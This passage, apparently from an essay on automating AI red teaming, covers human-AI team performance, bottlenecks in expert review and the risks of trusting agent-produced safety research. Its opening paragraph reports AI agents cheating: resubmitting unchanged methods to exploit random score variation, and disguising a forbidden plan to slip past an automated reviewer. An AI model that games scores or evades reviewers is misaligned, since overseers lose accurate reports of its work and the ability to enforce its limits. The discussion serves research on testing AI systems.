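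The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed which suspected cases counted as cheating and may miss tricks that another copy of itself would accept as reasonable.

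### People and AI working together

A laboratory that pairs people with AI may do worse than if it used only the better of the two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 recent experiments and found that such pairs scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Pairing improved performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, but reduced it when the AI was better.

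Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 420 papers published up to October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 70% of people working alone, but only about 36% of performances by whichever partner was better.

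The second comparison is demanding because picking the winner afterwards favours whichever side got lucky. It also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. If it holds, a testing team would probably do better to let agents run the variations and have people decide what to look for and whether the results are real, rather than have a person approve or rewrite every prompt an agent sends.

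### Which human skills gain weight

Persistence, having many testers and skill at routine attacks should all matter less when a script can keep trying after 613 failures. If everyone on a team uses the same agent, prompting skill will cause less of the difference in their results, and judgement will explain more of the variation that remains. Skill can look unimportant inside a selective laboratory for the same reason, because the people there differ little in skill.

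Choosing targets and checking results are likely to become the bottlenecks. Suppose agents report 400 possible failures a day, 10% of them real, and two experts can each check 40 reports a day. The team would confirm about eight real failures a day. Doubling the number of agents wouldn't change that, because the experts already get more reports than they can check. A third expert would raise the total to about 12. If better targets made 20% of the reports real, the original two experts would confirm about 16.

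*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it, partly because red teaming has no standard definition of success. It compares the push to automate red teaming with the earlier automation of content moderation. The comparison also suggests that if agents write the attacks and people only judge the replies, testers' days will look more like those of the moderators who reported so much distress.

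Human judges can be wrong as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated AI safety research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper predicts this even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, because much of the work is hard to check. A team that receives a polished report from an agent needs someone who is willing to doubt it and has time to rerun part of it. Sincere dissent and independence therefore become more important. A second agent from a different developer may also be a useful check if it doesn't share the first one's habits.

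Psychological safety probably matters more too, although agents have no careers to protect. If a tester makes a scoring mistake and doesn't report it for three days, the mistake spoils 150 results when the tester judges 50 replies a day by hand, but 150,000 when agents produce 50,000 replies a day.
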